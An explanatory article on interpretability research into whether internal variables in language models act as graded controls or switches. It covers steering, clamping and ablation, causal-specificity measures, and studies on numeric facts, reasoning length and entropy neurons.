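# Graded and switch-like internal variables for controlling neural network behaviour

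## What makes an internal variable a graded control and not a switch?

A neural network computes its output from its input through a long series of intermediate numbers, which researchers can overwrite while the network runs. An internal variable is any such quantity that someone can measure and set, such as the value of one artificial neuron or the amount of some learned property in a layer's output. Changing it can make a language model refuse fewer requests or answer in a different tone, without any change to its training or instructions.

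An internal variable is a graded control if each further change in it shifts the behaviour a little more, so that intermediate settings give intermediate results. It is a switch if it gives only two results, with the behaviour flipping from one to the other somewhere along the variable's range. A developer who wants a chatbot to be slightly more cautious about medical questions needs graded control, but a switch is enough to remove a behaviour altogether. Most of the evidence about such variables comes from language models, but the distinction comes from philosophers of causation, who drew it mainly to argue about genes.

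Setting a network's internal variables and watching the output is a fairly new experimental practice. In their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) trace its first hints to 2017 and 2018, when researchers began to force individual neurons on or off in networks that generate images, and then manipulated neurons to steer machine translation. Much of the earlier work was correlational. Researchers would train a small classifier to read some property, such as a word's grammatical role, from the network's intermediate numbers. If the classifier succeeded, the information was present, but the network might not use it. Setting the variable tests more directly whether it does.

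### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, which processes each token's vector separately. Both compute something from the vector and add the result back to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, a change that a researcher makes at layer 10 remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

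After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The next token comes from that distribution. Many experiments measure the probability of one particular token or behaviour; others use its log-odds, the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement:

log-odds = log( p / (1 − p) )

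With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, a probability of 0.9 has about 2.2, and a probability of 0.99 has about 4.6. The step from 0.9 to 0.99 looks small on a plot of probabilities but large on a plot of log-odds, so the same data can look flat or steep depending on which scale the researcher plots.

A model's activation h is the vector it computes at a given layer and token. Mueller and colleagues call each number in this vector a neuron. Neurons are convenient to study because anyone can list them and change them one at a time, but the properties people care about often do not correspond to single neurons. A property may instead correspond to a direction, which is a fixed vector v that represents a weighted mixture of many neurons. If v has length 1, the activation's position along it is the dot product v·h. In a toy example with three neurons, h = (2, 0, 1) and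 v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), so the position is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 1.2.

Finding useful directions takes extra machinery. A simple method is to average the activations over texts that have some property, average them again over texts that lack it, and subtract. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is more ambitious. It is an auxiliary network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions out of a very large set:

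h = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

Here each d is the direction of one feature, each f is that feature's current value, b is a constant vector and e is the part of the input the autoencoder failed to reproduce. For any given token, nearly all the feature values are zero. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which its value is high. One feature may respond to legal language, another to a particular city. Mueller and colleagues class sparse autoencoders as a correlational tool. A label describes what a feature occurs with, and it takes an intervention to find out whether the feature controls anything.

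### Steering, clamping and ablation

Activation steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength and v is the steering vector. In the toy example, a strength of 2 changes h from (2, 0, 1) to (3.2, 1.6, 1), and the position along v rises from 1.2 to 3.2. A negative strength moves h in the opposite direction. A strength of 5 means little on its own, because doubling the length of v has the same effect as doubling α. The researcher also has to choose which layer to add the vector at, and whether to add it at every token or only some.

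Clamping fixes a feature at a chosen value c whatever the input:

h′ = h + (c − f)d

The formula follows from the sum above, because replacing f by c in one term, with the other terms and the error e unchanged, changes the total by exactly (c − f)d. Steering adds the same amount on every input, while the change from clamping depends on the feature's current value. Suppose a feature has the value 3 on one token and 0 on another. Steering along d with strength 5 raises its coefficient in the sum to 8 on the first token and 5 on the second. Clamping at 5 sets it to 5 on both. If the feature were already at 9, clamping at 5 would lower it.

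Ablation takes away a variable's contribution by setting the variable z to a baseline:

z → z₀

The baseline is often zero, but it can also be an average over many inputs or a value from another input, and the choice affects the result. Ablating an SAE feature to zero is the same as clamping it with c = 0. Ablating a direction v of length 1 to zero means subtracting the activation's component along v, which gives h′ = h − (v·h)v. The toy activation becomes (1.28, −0.96, 1), whose position along v is 0.

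What an experimenter usually reports after an ablation is the change in some output measure m. Mueller and colleagues put it in the terms of causal mediation analysis, a statistical framework for asking how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, and call the quantity the indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Both runs use the same input x. In one run, z keeps its natural value z₁. In the other, the experimenter sets z to z₂, and "do" marks this intervention.

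This formula uses only two settings of the variable, so it can show that the variable matters for this input but not how the output behaves between those settings. For example, a model might refuse a request with probability 0.9 when the variable has its natural value of 4, and with probability 0.1 when the variable is ablated to 0. The indirect effect would be 0.8 whether the probabilities at settings 1, 2 and 3 were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 (a steady climb) or 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 (a switch). It would also be 0.8 if the probability peaked at 0.98 halfway and then fell.

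To tell a graded control from a switch, a researcher needs a response curve, which is the output measured at many settings of the variable. Steering and clamping suit this because α and c can take any value, so the researcher can sweep through settings by rerunning the model at each one. Ablating a variable partially, by a half or a quarter, also amounts to a sweep. If the behaviour flips between strengths of 5 and 10, testing 6, 7, 8 and 9 may reveal a gentle slope. A change is abrupt only relative to the settings tested, so a claim that a variable is a switch needs closely spaced points around the jump.

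### Woodward's radio

The philosophical vocabulary for this distinction comes largely from James Woodward, who in 2010 contrasted two controls on a radio. The tuning dial has many positions, which let the listener choose among many stations. The power switch is also a cause of what the listener hears, but it can't be used to choose a station. Woodward calls the dial the more specific cause because it gives fine-grained control over the effect.

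*What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for* (Ferreira Ruiz, 2021) defines causal specificity in terms of a mapping from states of the cause to states of the effect that holds under intervention. The cause and the effect must each have a number of possible states. A given state of the cause should always lead to the same state of the effect, not too many states of the cause should lead to the same effect, and most states of the effect should be reachable by some setting of the cause. The closer the mapping is to one-to-one, the more specific the relation.

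The discussion arose from a biological example, the making of RNA. Many different changes in a DNA sequence produce many different RNA sequences, so DNA resembles the dial. The enzyme RNA polymerase is just as necessary, but changes to it mostly slow the process or stop it. Some philosophers have used this contrast to argue that genes deserve a special place among the causes of development, and others have replied that some non-genetic factors are also highly specific. The vocabulary is useful here whether or not that dispute is settled.

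The radio lacks a natural order among its stations, and such an order matters for controlling a network. Turning the dial further brings in a different station rather than more of something, and hearing two stations doesn't help anyone guess the next. The refrigerator thermostat in *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* (Baxter, 2019) is a better model of graded control. It has six settings, each with its own temperature. Setting 2 brings the refrigerator to 2.5 degrees and setting 3 to 5 degrees, so someone who has seen those two results can guess that setting 4 will be warmer still.

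Woodward distinguished the specificity of a cause from its stability, which Weber summarises in *Coherent Causal Control* as the range of conditions under which a causal dependency holds. In the radio example, the dial gives fine-grained control over the station only while the power is on. With the power off, every position gives silence. The power switch works at any dial position, so it is the coarser but more stable control. For an internal variable, the background conditions include the prompt, the earlier tokens of the conversation and the settings of other variables. A direction that gives finely graded control on one prompt may do nothing on another, and a response curve from a single prompt cannot rule that out.

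### Counting control in bits

Woodward explains what makes one cause more specific than another but does not quantify specificity. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015) proposed a measure based on information theory in *Measuring Causal Specificity*. They developed it for biology and applied it to a simple model of messenger RNA production. The mathematics does not depend on genes, so a made-up steering experiment can illustrate the measure.

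The idea is to ask how much an observer learns about the effect from being told which setting the experimenter imposed on the cause. Uncertainty about the effect E is its entropy, H(E) = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible outputs and p is the probability of each. The specificity of the cause C is the mutual information between the imposed setting and the effect:

I(Ĉ; E) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

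The hat in Ĉ means that an intervention fixed the value of C. H(E | Ĉ) is the uncertainty about E that remains once the observer knows that value.

Suppose a researcher chooses among eight equally likely steering strengths and records the probability that the model refuses a borderline request. Knowing the strength leaves no uncertainty about the output, so the specificity equals H(E). If each strength gives a different output, the specificity is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If four strengths give one output and the other four give another, it is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The table also includes a case where the eight outputs all differ but come in a jumbled order.

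| Steering setting | Ordered outputs | Two outputs | Scrambled outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 30% | 10% | 80% |
| 4 | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| 6 | 60% | 80% | 20% |
| 7 | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| 8 | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Mutual information | 3 bits | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Rank correlation | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.05 |

The scrambled variable scores the full 3 bits because mutual information depends only on which settings lead to which outputs, regardless of the order of the labels. An operator with a complete lookup table could use this variable to get any of the eight refusal rates. Without the lookup table, the operator couldn't tell whether turning the variable up one setting would raise or lower the refusal rate. Graded control therefore needs order as well as many distinct outputs. The last row of the table gives a conventional measure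 of order, the rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities always rise together and near 0 when there is no upward or downward trend. Order alone is not enough either, since the two-output variable is a switch despite its high rank correlation of 0.87.

A specificity measured in bits depends on several choices that a network experiment has to state, including the range of settings. Griffiths and colleagues show that the specificity of a cause is well defined only with a probability distribution over its states. In a steering experiment, the researcher supplies that distribution by choosing which strengths to try. If the sweep for the two-output variable is shifted so that seven of the eight strengths fall below the jump, the specificity drops to about 0.54 bits. If all eight fall below it, the specificity is 0 bits, and the variable seems to have no effect.

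Another choice is how finely to divide the output. Suppose four strengths give refusal probabilities of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 per cent and the other four give 98.7, 98.8, 98.9 and 99.0 per cent. These are eight distinct outputs, or 3 bits, but rounding to the nearest ten per cent leaves only two outputs, or 1 bit, which matches the switch-like shape of the curve.

Specificity also depends on whether the effect is a probability or a single reply. A single reply is either a refusal or not, so no variable can score more than 1 bit against it. If the eight ordered refusal rates in the table are treated as the chances of refusal in one sampled reply, the specificity of the ordered variable falls from 3 bits to about 0.17. The two-output variable falls only to about 0.40 and now has the higher score. Knowing whether the strength was 4 or 5 barely helps to predict whether the next reply will be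 a refusal, but it is enough to predict the refusal rate over a thousand replies. The response curve for this kind of behaviour therefore plots probabilities or rates, and the variable is graded in its effect on those.

Ferreira Ruiz makes the more basic objection that specificity conflates two independent properties, which she calls repertoire (how many states the cause and the effect have) and connectedness (how close the mapping is to one-to-one). An ordinary switch has a tiny repertoire but perfect connectedness, since each of its two positions has its own effect. It can count as minimally or maximally specific, depending on which property gets more weight. Her example of a car radio shows how the two can offset each other. One dial has four positions and four stations. Another has twenty positions, but twelve carry the same Genesis programme, three carry the same country music, and the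 other five each carry something different. If all positions are equally likely, the four-position dial scores 2 bits and the twenty-position dial scores about 1.93, even though the larger dial offers seven programmes and the smaller one four.

The measure also gives 1 bit both to a cause with two settings and two outcomes and to a cause with four settings that lead in pairs to the same two outcomes. This may be a defect for biology, as she thinks. In a neural network, a steering strength can take any number of values, so the control itself is never a two-position switch. If it acts like one, the rest of the network is turning many settings into two outcomes, and only a sweep can establish this. An ablation has two settings because the experimenter chose two. It therefore cannot score above 1 bit for any variable, and a low score is no evidence that the variable is a switch. It is sensible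 to report the curve itself and treat the bits and the rank correlation as summaries of it.

Investigators do not always want fine control. Baxter (2018) argues in *When Causal Specificity Is Too Much of a Good Thing* that specificity is not explanatorily relevant to loss-of-function studies, in which biologists disable a gene to find out what it does. Weber notes that even a switch-like variable can bring many downstream variables into one coherent state.

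## Which internal variables change an output by degrees?

A response curve is easiest to read when the output is numerical, such as a year, a length in tokens or the spread of a probability distribution. These outputs can rise or fall by small amounts, so an experimenter can see directly whether a bigger change inside the network produces a bigger change in the output. Researchers have found internal variables that change each of these three outputs by degrees, but the response curves are far from straight. Some have steps and flat stretches, and a few reverse direction.

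### Years, populations and other numeric facts

Llama 2 13B, an open model Meta released in 2023, correctly answers 1902 when asked for the philosopher Karl Popper's year of birth. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) searched the model's activations for directions that correlate with numeric answers like this one, then shifted the activations along those directions to see whether the answers changed.

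They began with six properties: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each property, they took 1,000 well-known people or places from the database Wikidata and asked the model for the value. They recorded the activation at the last token of the name and the number the model gave. The answers did not have to be correct, because the aim was to find directions that correlate with the model's outputs, including its mistakes.

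Each activation is a list of 5,120 numbers. With only 1,000 examples, an ordinary regression could fit the answers perfectly by chance. Heinzerling and Inui instead used partial least squares, which builds its prediction from a few directions. The first is the direction w of length 1 for which the position w·h has the greatest covariance with the answer y:

w₁ = the w that maximises cov(w·h, y), with ‖w‖ = 1

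Partial least squares in effect weights each neuron by how strongly it varies with the model's birth-year answers, which gives a first direction. It then removes what that direction accounts for and looks for the next one in the remainder. Principal component analysis would instead pick the directions along which the activations vary most, whether or not that variation relates to birth years. Seven partial least squares directions explained 91 per cent of the variance in the model's answers. When the researchers shuffled the answers as a control, the method found nothing predictive.

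To test whether these directions control the answers, they steered along one direction at a time, using 100 people or places per property that were excluded from the search. They varied the steering strength in 80 steps across the range seen in natural activations, rescaled here to −1 to 1. They made the change at five neighbouring layers and at up to four tokens around the name, because a network can partly undo a change made in only one place. They then measured the Spearman rank correlation between the steering strength and the number in the reply.

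The table shows some of the replies for Popper along the fifth birth-year direction and for the German town of Zittau along the first population direction.

| Steering strength | Popper's birth year | Population of Zittau |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1880 | 12,000 |
| −0.3 | 1882 | 25,000 |
| −0.1 | 1882 | 40,000 |
| 0 (no change) | 1902 | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 1902 | 10 million |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1.3 billion |
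| 0.5 | 1964 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.7 | 1968 | 7.5 billion |
| 1.0 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |
| Rank correlation over the sweep | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Control over Popper's birth year is graded but coarse in this column. The year never moves the wrong way, but the replies Heinzerling and Inui print for 21 strengths contain only eight different years. The reply is 1882 at six strengths in a row, yet it jumps from 1968 to 2012 when the strength rises from 0.7 to 0.8. If the 21 strengths are equally likely, the information measure of Griffiths and colleagues gives about 2.8 bits, compared with 4.4 bits if every strength had produced a different year.

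The reply also stays at 1902 when the strength rises from 0 to 0.1. Other directions have wider flat stretches around zero. Along the fourth, the reply doesn't change between −0.1 and 0.1, and along the second it is 1902 at every strength from −1.0 to 0.2. A researcher who tried only small strengths could easily conclude that these directions do nothing. The flat stretches probably occur partly because the reply shows only the most likely tokens. Changing the strength can shift the probabilities without changing the reply, until another digit becomes the most likely.

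The first direction has the closest statistical relation to the model's answers, but it gives worse control over Popper's birth year than the fifth. As the strength becomes more negative, the reply goes from 1883 to 1619, stays there for four settings, and then rises to 1888. The rank correlation for this erratic sequence is still 0.91.

For Zittau, the problem is the size of the jumps. The unedited model gives the population as 40,000, and an edit strength of 0.1 raises this to 10 million, 250 times as many. From 0.5 upwards, the model answers 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model falls back on figures that are common in its training text, since 1.3 billion was once the population of China and 7.5 billion that of the Earth. How the model splits numbers into tokens may also contribute. The reply also changes from digits to a number word between 40,000 and 10 million.

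Both columns of the table have a rank correlation of 0.98 because the Spearman measure compares the order of the replies with the order of the strengths, without using their sizes. Replies of 10, 20, 30 and 40 would therefore score the same as replies of 10, 11, 12 and 7.5 billion. A rank correlation cannot establish proportional control, in which equal changes in strength produce equal changes in the answer, or at least equal percentage changes. It also cannot rule out a switch, since the two-output variable in the earlier refusal example scored 0.87.

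The replies to individual questions are better evidence of grading than the average correlations, because they include many intermediate values. Over the 100 held-out cases, the mean correlation in Llama 2 13B was 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation and 0.90 for the year a person's career began, a property the researchers added later. It was 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude, which has no consistent order because it wraps around at 180 degrees.

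How well a researcher can predict a number from the activations is evidently a poor guide to how well the same directions will change it. Heinzerling and Inui's regressions explained 79 per cent of the variance for both population and longitude. Elevation was the hardest to predict, at 43 per cent, yet it was among the easiest to steer. These results fit poorly with Heinzerling and Inui's interpretation that the low steering figures for population and longitude mean the model represents them less well.

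Steering one property also moved others. Pushing along the birth-year direction shifted the model's death years, with a mean correlation of 0.68. Some of this is reasonable, since people born later tend to die later, but unrelated properties moved too. In Llama 2 13B, the mean correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the rest. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the figures were 0.65 and 0.53, so steering affected the intended property only slightly more than unrelated ones. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may use a shared scale from small numbers to large ones, which the context turns into a year or a height, but they did not test this. They also acknowledge that steering along a single direction may be too crude, because most of the predictive information about each property occupies two to six dimensions.

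El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) later extended the work to Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*. They asked the models to compare two people or places, for instance whether one person was born before another. They then shifted the activation of the second name along a direction found by partial least squares and counted how many yes/no answers changed. For birth and death years in Llama 3, this changed far more answers than shifting along a random direction, at least when the shift was in the first half of the layers. The difference was small for latitude, where the model's unedited answers had been little better than guessing.

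These results make it more likely that models use such directions in reasoning as well as in recall, but they cannot show graded control because a yes/no answer has only two values. El-Shangiti and colleagues also counted a change in either direction as a success, so their figures do not show whether moving a birth year later produced the answer that a later year implies. They did not study how steering strength affects the result, which they list as a limitation.

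### The length of a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. The working ends when the model generates a special marker, and its length can range from a few hundred tokens to well over ten thousand. Controlling this length is useful because longer working takes more compute and sometimes gives better answers.

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, first tested whether the length of a model's reasoning can be predicted before the reasoning begins. They used five open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters: four versions of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ. Using mathematics problems in five grades of difficulty, they trained a linear probe to predict the length from the activation at the marker that opens the reasoning. On problems outside the training set, the correlation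 between predicted and actual length was above 0.8, and predictions from later layers were better.

The researchers conclude that the models plan how long to reason, but the probe alone supports a weaker claim. Harder problems take longer, so a probe that detected only signs of difficulty in the question would also predict reasoning length.

To find a steering direction, they averaged the activations for each grade of difficulty and subtracted the average for the easiest grade, which gave one difference vector for each of grades 2 to 5. The four vectors point almost exactly the same way, with cosine similarities around 0.99, where 1 means identical directions. Some of this similarity is expected, since all four calculations subtract the same average. If the activations for the easiest problems differed from those for all the others, the four vectors would be similar even with no order among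 grades 2 to 5. The vectors' lengths are more informative, and they increase with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens that the harder problems take.

Sheng and colleagues then averaged the four vectors and steered with the average at nine strengths from −0.2 to 0.2. They added the vector at every layer and every token, so its effects could build up even at these small strengths. The next table shows the mean number of reasoning tokens, with the percentage of correct answers in brackets, for three of the Qwen models. The code task is to work out what a short program does, and the science questions are at graduate level.

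| Strength | 1.5B, code | 7B, code | 14B, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 1,972 (26.3) | 281 (61.9) | 886 (15.4) |
| −0.15 | 2,570 (23.0) | 358 (66.8) | 2,289 (18.0) |
| −0.10 | 3,113 (18.3) | 678 (72.7) | 3,910 (23.2) |
| −0.05 | 3,943 (13.2) | 1,210 (79.3) | 6,035 (44.3) |
| 0 | 4,682 (8.7) | 1,626 (79.2) | 6,366 (50.8) |
| 0.05 | 5,856 (5.5) | 2,198 (79.3) | 6,168 (52.0) |
| 0.10 | 7,121 (2.3) | 2,943 (74.6) | 5,927 (51.6) |
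| 0.15 | 8,660 (1.4) | 3,701 (80.2) | 5,463 (51.8) |
| 0.20 | 10,482 (0.8) | 4,688 (80.9) | 5,137 (50.2) |

The two code columns show graded control more clearly than anything in the numeric experiments. Every increase in strength lengthens the reasoning. For the smallest model, the spacing is also regular, since each increase of 0.05 multiplies the length by 1.19 to 1.30. A user who had seen the lengths at only two or three of these settings could estimate the others well.

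A graded pattern like this could arise from a single either/or event, stopping or continuing, repeated over thousands of tokens. Suppose the model has the same small probability q of ending its reasoning at each token. The expected length is then 1/q, so a probability of 0.001 gives about 1,000 tokens. If each unit of steering strength lowers the log-odds of stopping by a fixed amount, it multiplies q by a roughly constant factor and divides the expected length by the same factor. This is at best an approximation, because real stopping probabilities vary a great deal from token to token.

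As required, negative steering raised the model's score for the closing marker and positive steering lowered it. This score changed much more than the scores for randomly chosen tokens or for the marker that ends the whole text. The length of the final answer, after the reasoning, hardly changed.

Sheng and colleagues also tried multiplying the closing marker's score by a constant instead of steering. With a factor of 0.8, the 1.5B model reasoned for about 16,000 tokens on a set of mathematics problems, close to the maximum allowed, and got almost nothing right. With a factor of 2, the 7B model cut its reasoning from about 3,400 tokens to 1,000 but then wrote answers of nearly 5,800 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 92 to 56 per cent. The researchers infer that the marker's score is a result of the planning and not its cause. The comparison with steering is not quite fair, though, because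 multiplying a score changes it by a different amount at every token. Subtracting a constant would have been closer to what steering does.

They also report that positive steering raises the scores of words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", which often introduce a second look at the problem, and they take this as a sign that the control is not superficial. But the reported change for "Wait" at the highest strength is less than one ten-millionth, far too small to affect what the model writes.

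The 14B model on science questions is an exception. Its reasoning gets longer as the strength rises to 0, then gets shorter, so the rank correlation over the nine settings is only 0.47. On the code task, the same model's reasoning gets steadily longer across the whole range. In a model based on Llama 8B, the researchers had to use strengths ten times smaller, and the lengths on mathematics problems rose unevenly from about 3,000 to 3,700 tokens. Knowing which strength works for one model is therefore little help in choosing a strength for another.

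Longer reasoning did not reliably improve answers. On three sets of mathematics problems, moderate positive steering raised average accuracy by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest single gain was 5.8 points, for the 14B model on a competition exam. With eight sampled answers to each of the exam's 30 problems, that is 14 more correct answers out of 240. Strong negative steering reduced accuracy much more on difficult questions, as the science column shows, than on easy ones. On the lowest grade of mathematics problems, for example, it removed many tokens with little loss of accuracy.

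For the 1.5B model on code, accuracy fell from 26 per cent to below 1 per cent as the reasoning got longer. In very long responses this model tends to stop following its instructions, and some responses reached the length limit before giving an answer. The steering vector controls length well in this case, but someone who used it to lengthen the reasoning in order to improve the answers would have made them worse.

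### The spread of the next-token distribution

A language model can be more or less confident in its next token without changing which token it ranks first. The usual measure is the entropy of the next-token distribution, which rises as more tokens share the probability. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how a few neurons in the last layer control this entropy.

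Earlier researchers had noticed these neurons in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, because they were puzzling. Their output weights are unusually large, which training discourages, yet they have almost no direct effect on the token scores. Gurnee and colleagues, who named them entropy neurons, had shown that turning them up changes the entropy more than turning up other neurons does, but nobody had shown how this happens.

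The explanation lies in how the model turns the vector from its last layer into scores. It first normalises the vector by subtracting the average of its numbers and dividing by their standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a large table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get one score per token. In the smallest GPT-2, this matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 scores. Stolfo and colleagues found that about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional space have almost no effect on any score, and that the entropy neurons write almost entirely along those directions.

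Writing there still makes the vector longer, so the normalisation divides everything by a larger number. Let u be the part of the vector that affects the scores and n the part that the neuron adds, at right angles to u. If nothing else lies along the neuron's direction, all the scores are multiplied by

s = 1 / √(1 + (‖n‖/‖u‖)²)

The value of s is 1 when the neuron contributes nothing, about 0.71 when n is as long as u, and about 0.45 when n is twice as long. Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, which the softmax turns into probabilities of about 87, 12 and 2 per cent. Halving the scores changes the probabilities to about 67, 24 and 9 per cent and raises the entropy from 0.64 to 1.20 bits, but keeps the tokens in the same order. Because s falls smoothly as the neuron's contribution grows, this variable should give graded control without the steps that appear in birth years.

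Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by ablating neurons, which meant setting each one to its average value, and measuring the change in the model's prediction error. They then repeated this with the divisor in the normalisation held fixed. The two results were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons the effect was much smaller with the divisor fixed, and in some cases most of it disappeared. They also found entropy neurons in several other models, up to Llama 2 7B, where ablating them changed the entropy considerably but seldom changed the top-ranked token. Because these ablations compare only two settings, the evidence for a graded response comes from the mathematics of the normalisation and the earlier experiments that increased the neurons' activations.

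The neurons appear to hedge against overconfidence. In one test, the small GPT-2 received a passage of 100 tokens twice in a row. The model becomes very confident during the repeat because it can copy the earlier text, and one entropy neuron becomes more active. Preventing that neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average reduced the entropy by up to 70 per cent. On ordinary text, the same neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse but prevents very large errors when the model is confident and wrong.

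The paper also describes token frequency neurons, which move the distribution towards or away from the overall frequencies of words in the training text. They directly raise the scores of some tokens relative to others.

Later work supported this account of the mechanism. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-2 models to divide by a constant instead of the standard deviation. If entropy neurons work through division by the standard deviation, they should have no effect in the retrained models. In the medium-sized model, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons did not change prediction error. The model had also become overconfident, with its average entropy down from 2.86 to 2.53, but Baroni and colleagues think the loss of the entropy neurons' effect is only part of the reason.

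The claim that entropy neurons do not change the top token needs some qualification. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models a false statement, such as that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, and then asked them to complete the same sentence. A model can copy the falsehood, answer with what it learned in training, or produce something else. The researchers set 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, to their average values. Of the answers that had been neither the falsehood nor the learned fact, 2.5 per cent changed to the falsehood, compared with 0.3 per cent when they ablated random neurons. Of the answers that had matched the learned fact, only 0.4 per cent changed to the falsehood.

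The top token does sometimes change, though not often. Rescaling alone could not cause this, because dividing every score by the same number preserves their order. But the dozen or so directions do have a very slight effect on the scores, and some models add a learned constant after the normalisation, which does not shrink with the rest. Tighidet and colleagues also found that entropy neurons in Llama 3 8B have lower weights than other neurons. Large weights first drew attention to entropy neurons, but they are not a reliable way to find them in newer models.

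Entropy neurons explain only some aspects of a model's confidence. Models trained further to act as assistants often differ in confidence from their base models, but *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with similar weights. The paper concludes that these neurons cannot explain the difference. That conclusion may be too strong, because the same neurons could be more active in one model than in the other. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) treats the confidence a model expresses in words, such as a claim to be 90 per cent sure, as a separate question from the calibration of its output probabilities. Turning up an entropy neuron would flatten the next-token distribution, but it would not necessarily lower the confidence the model states.

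## Why can a steady increase in steering produce a sudden change?

Many of the behaviours that developers want to control have two possible outcomes, unlike quantities such as a year or a length in tokens. A model agrees with a statement or disagrees, and it answers a request or refuses. The response curve for such a behaviour plots a probability, which cannot keep rising by the same amount at every step because it cannot exceed 1. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for how the curve bends.

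### Equal steps in log-odds

The derivation assumes that a concept has its own direction d in activation space, almost at right angles to the directions of other concepts. The probability that the model's output shows the concept then depends on the activation h through a simple linear readout, whose weights w point along d:

p = σ(w·h + b₀), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns log-odds into a probability, so the expression in its brackets is the concept's log-odds. Bigelow and colleagues write the steering strength as m. Steering replaces h with h + md, which gives

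log-odds after steering = w·h + b₀ + m(w·d) = log-odds before steering + am

The number a = w·d does not depend on h. Each unit of strength therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds, whatever the input. (At one point the paper puts a minus sign in front of the log-odds inside σ. That would make steering towards a concept reduce its probability, so the sign is a mistake.)

Suppose that a behaviour has log-odds of −4 without steering and that each unit of strength adds 2.

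| Strength m | Log-odds, 2m − 4 | Probability | Change from previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | |
| 1 | −2 | 0.12 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.38 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.88 | +0.38 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.98 | +0.10 |

As the steering strength m increases, the log-odds rise in a straight line, while the probability follows an S-shaped curve. The slope of that curve is a·p(1 − p), which is 0.5 per unit of strength at m = 2 but about 0.035 at m = 0. A small increase in strength therefore raises the probability about 14 times as much in the middle of the curve as at the start.

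The probability rises smoothly in this example. Strengths of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 give probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, so fine adjustments give an operator graded control. Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 means adding about 4.4 to the log-odds, which takes 2.2 units of strength here. If each unit of strength added 40 to the log-odds, the same rise would take only 0.11 units, and an experimenter who tested only whole-number strengths would report a switch.

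The starting point also matters. If a rare behaviour began at log-odds of −10 and each unit of steering again added 2, its probability would stay below 0.02 for strengths from 0 to 3 but reach 0.98 at a strength of 7.

### Steering combined with examples in the prompt

A developer can also change a model's behaviour by filling the prompt with examples of the desired answers. Bigelow and colleagues treat these examples as evidence in Bayes' rule. In log-odds form, the rule adds the log-odds before the evidence to a term for how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over the other. On their account, steering changes the prior log-odds, and the examples supply the evidence term.

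If every example counted equally, N examples would add an amount proportional to N. Earlier work on long prompts had found diminishing returns, so the formula uses a power of N instead:

log-odds = am + b + γNᵏ

Here b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples, γ sets how much the examples count, and k is between 0 and 1. The target behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass 0. As long as am + b is negative, solving for N gives the number of examples at which this happens, the crossover point:

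N* = ( −(am + b) / γ )^(1/k)

Adding a term √N to the earlier example (γ = 1 and k = ½) makes the log-odds 2m − 4 + √N. The crossover then comes at 16 examples without steering, 4 with a steering strength of 1, and 0 with a strength of 2. A strength of −1, which steers in the opposite direction, raises it to 36 examples.

The same increase in steering strength can therefore have a large effect on one prompt and almost none on another. With 4 examples in the prompt, raising m from 0 to 2 increases the probability from 0.12 to 0.88. With 100 examples, the probability is already 0.998 at m = 0, so steering can barely raise it. On a chart of steering strength against number of examples, the crossover points form a boundary between a region where the target behaviour dominates and one where it doesn't. Bigelow and colleagues call these regions phases. In the formula, the probability changes smoothly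 across the boundary, though fastest there, so the break is less sharp than the word "phases" suggests.

### Tests on yes/no questions about personas

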